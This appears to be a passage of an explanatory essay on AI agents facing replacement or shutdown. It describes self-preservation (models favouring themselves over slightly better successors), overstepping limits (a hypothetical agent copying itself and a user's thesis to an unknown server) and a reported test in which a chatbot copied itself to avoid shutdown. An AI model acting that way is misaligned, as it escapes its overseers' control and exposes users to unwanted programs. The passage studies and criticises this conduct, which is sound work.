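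An agent facing replacement may know something useful, such as that its successor has failed on a rare kind of dive. It should report the failure and leave the decision to its principal. The principal should check the evidence before acting on the report, because Migliarini and colleagues found, as Zhang and colleagues note, that models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better.

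The fourth case is the most sympathetic breach, because the agent means to help. Suppose a user's laptop is failing and an agent copies itself, along with her unfinished thesis, to a server she has never heard of. She needed the thesis saved, but the copy of the agent is a second program that may hold her passwords, and she doesn't know she has to stop it. The agent should have saved the thesis to her backup folder, or asked her first if it didn't have permission to save files. The breach would be less serious if the agent told her about the copy at once and deleted it when she asked, but she would still have reason to find out why it happened.

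Copying alone is weak evidence of a model's motive. In one well-known test, researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, told it that the company had dropped that aim and was therefore shutting it down, and explained how it could copy itself to a new server. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded from the story that such systems "want to survive like we do". But given those instructions, a model that cared only about its assigned goal would have had enough reason to copy itself.

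The agent's developer could learn more by repeating the laptop scenario with the thesis already safe in the user's backup folder. If the agent still copied itself, protecting the thesis wasn't the reason.
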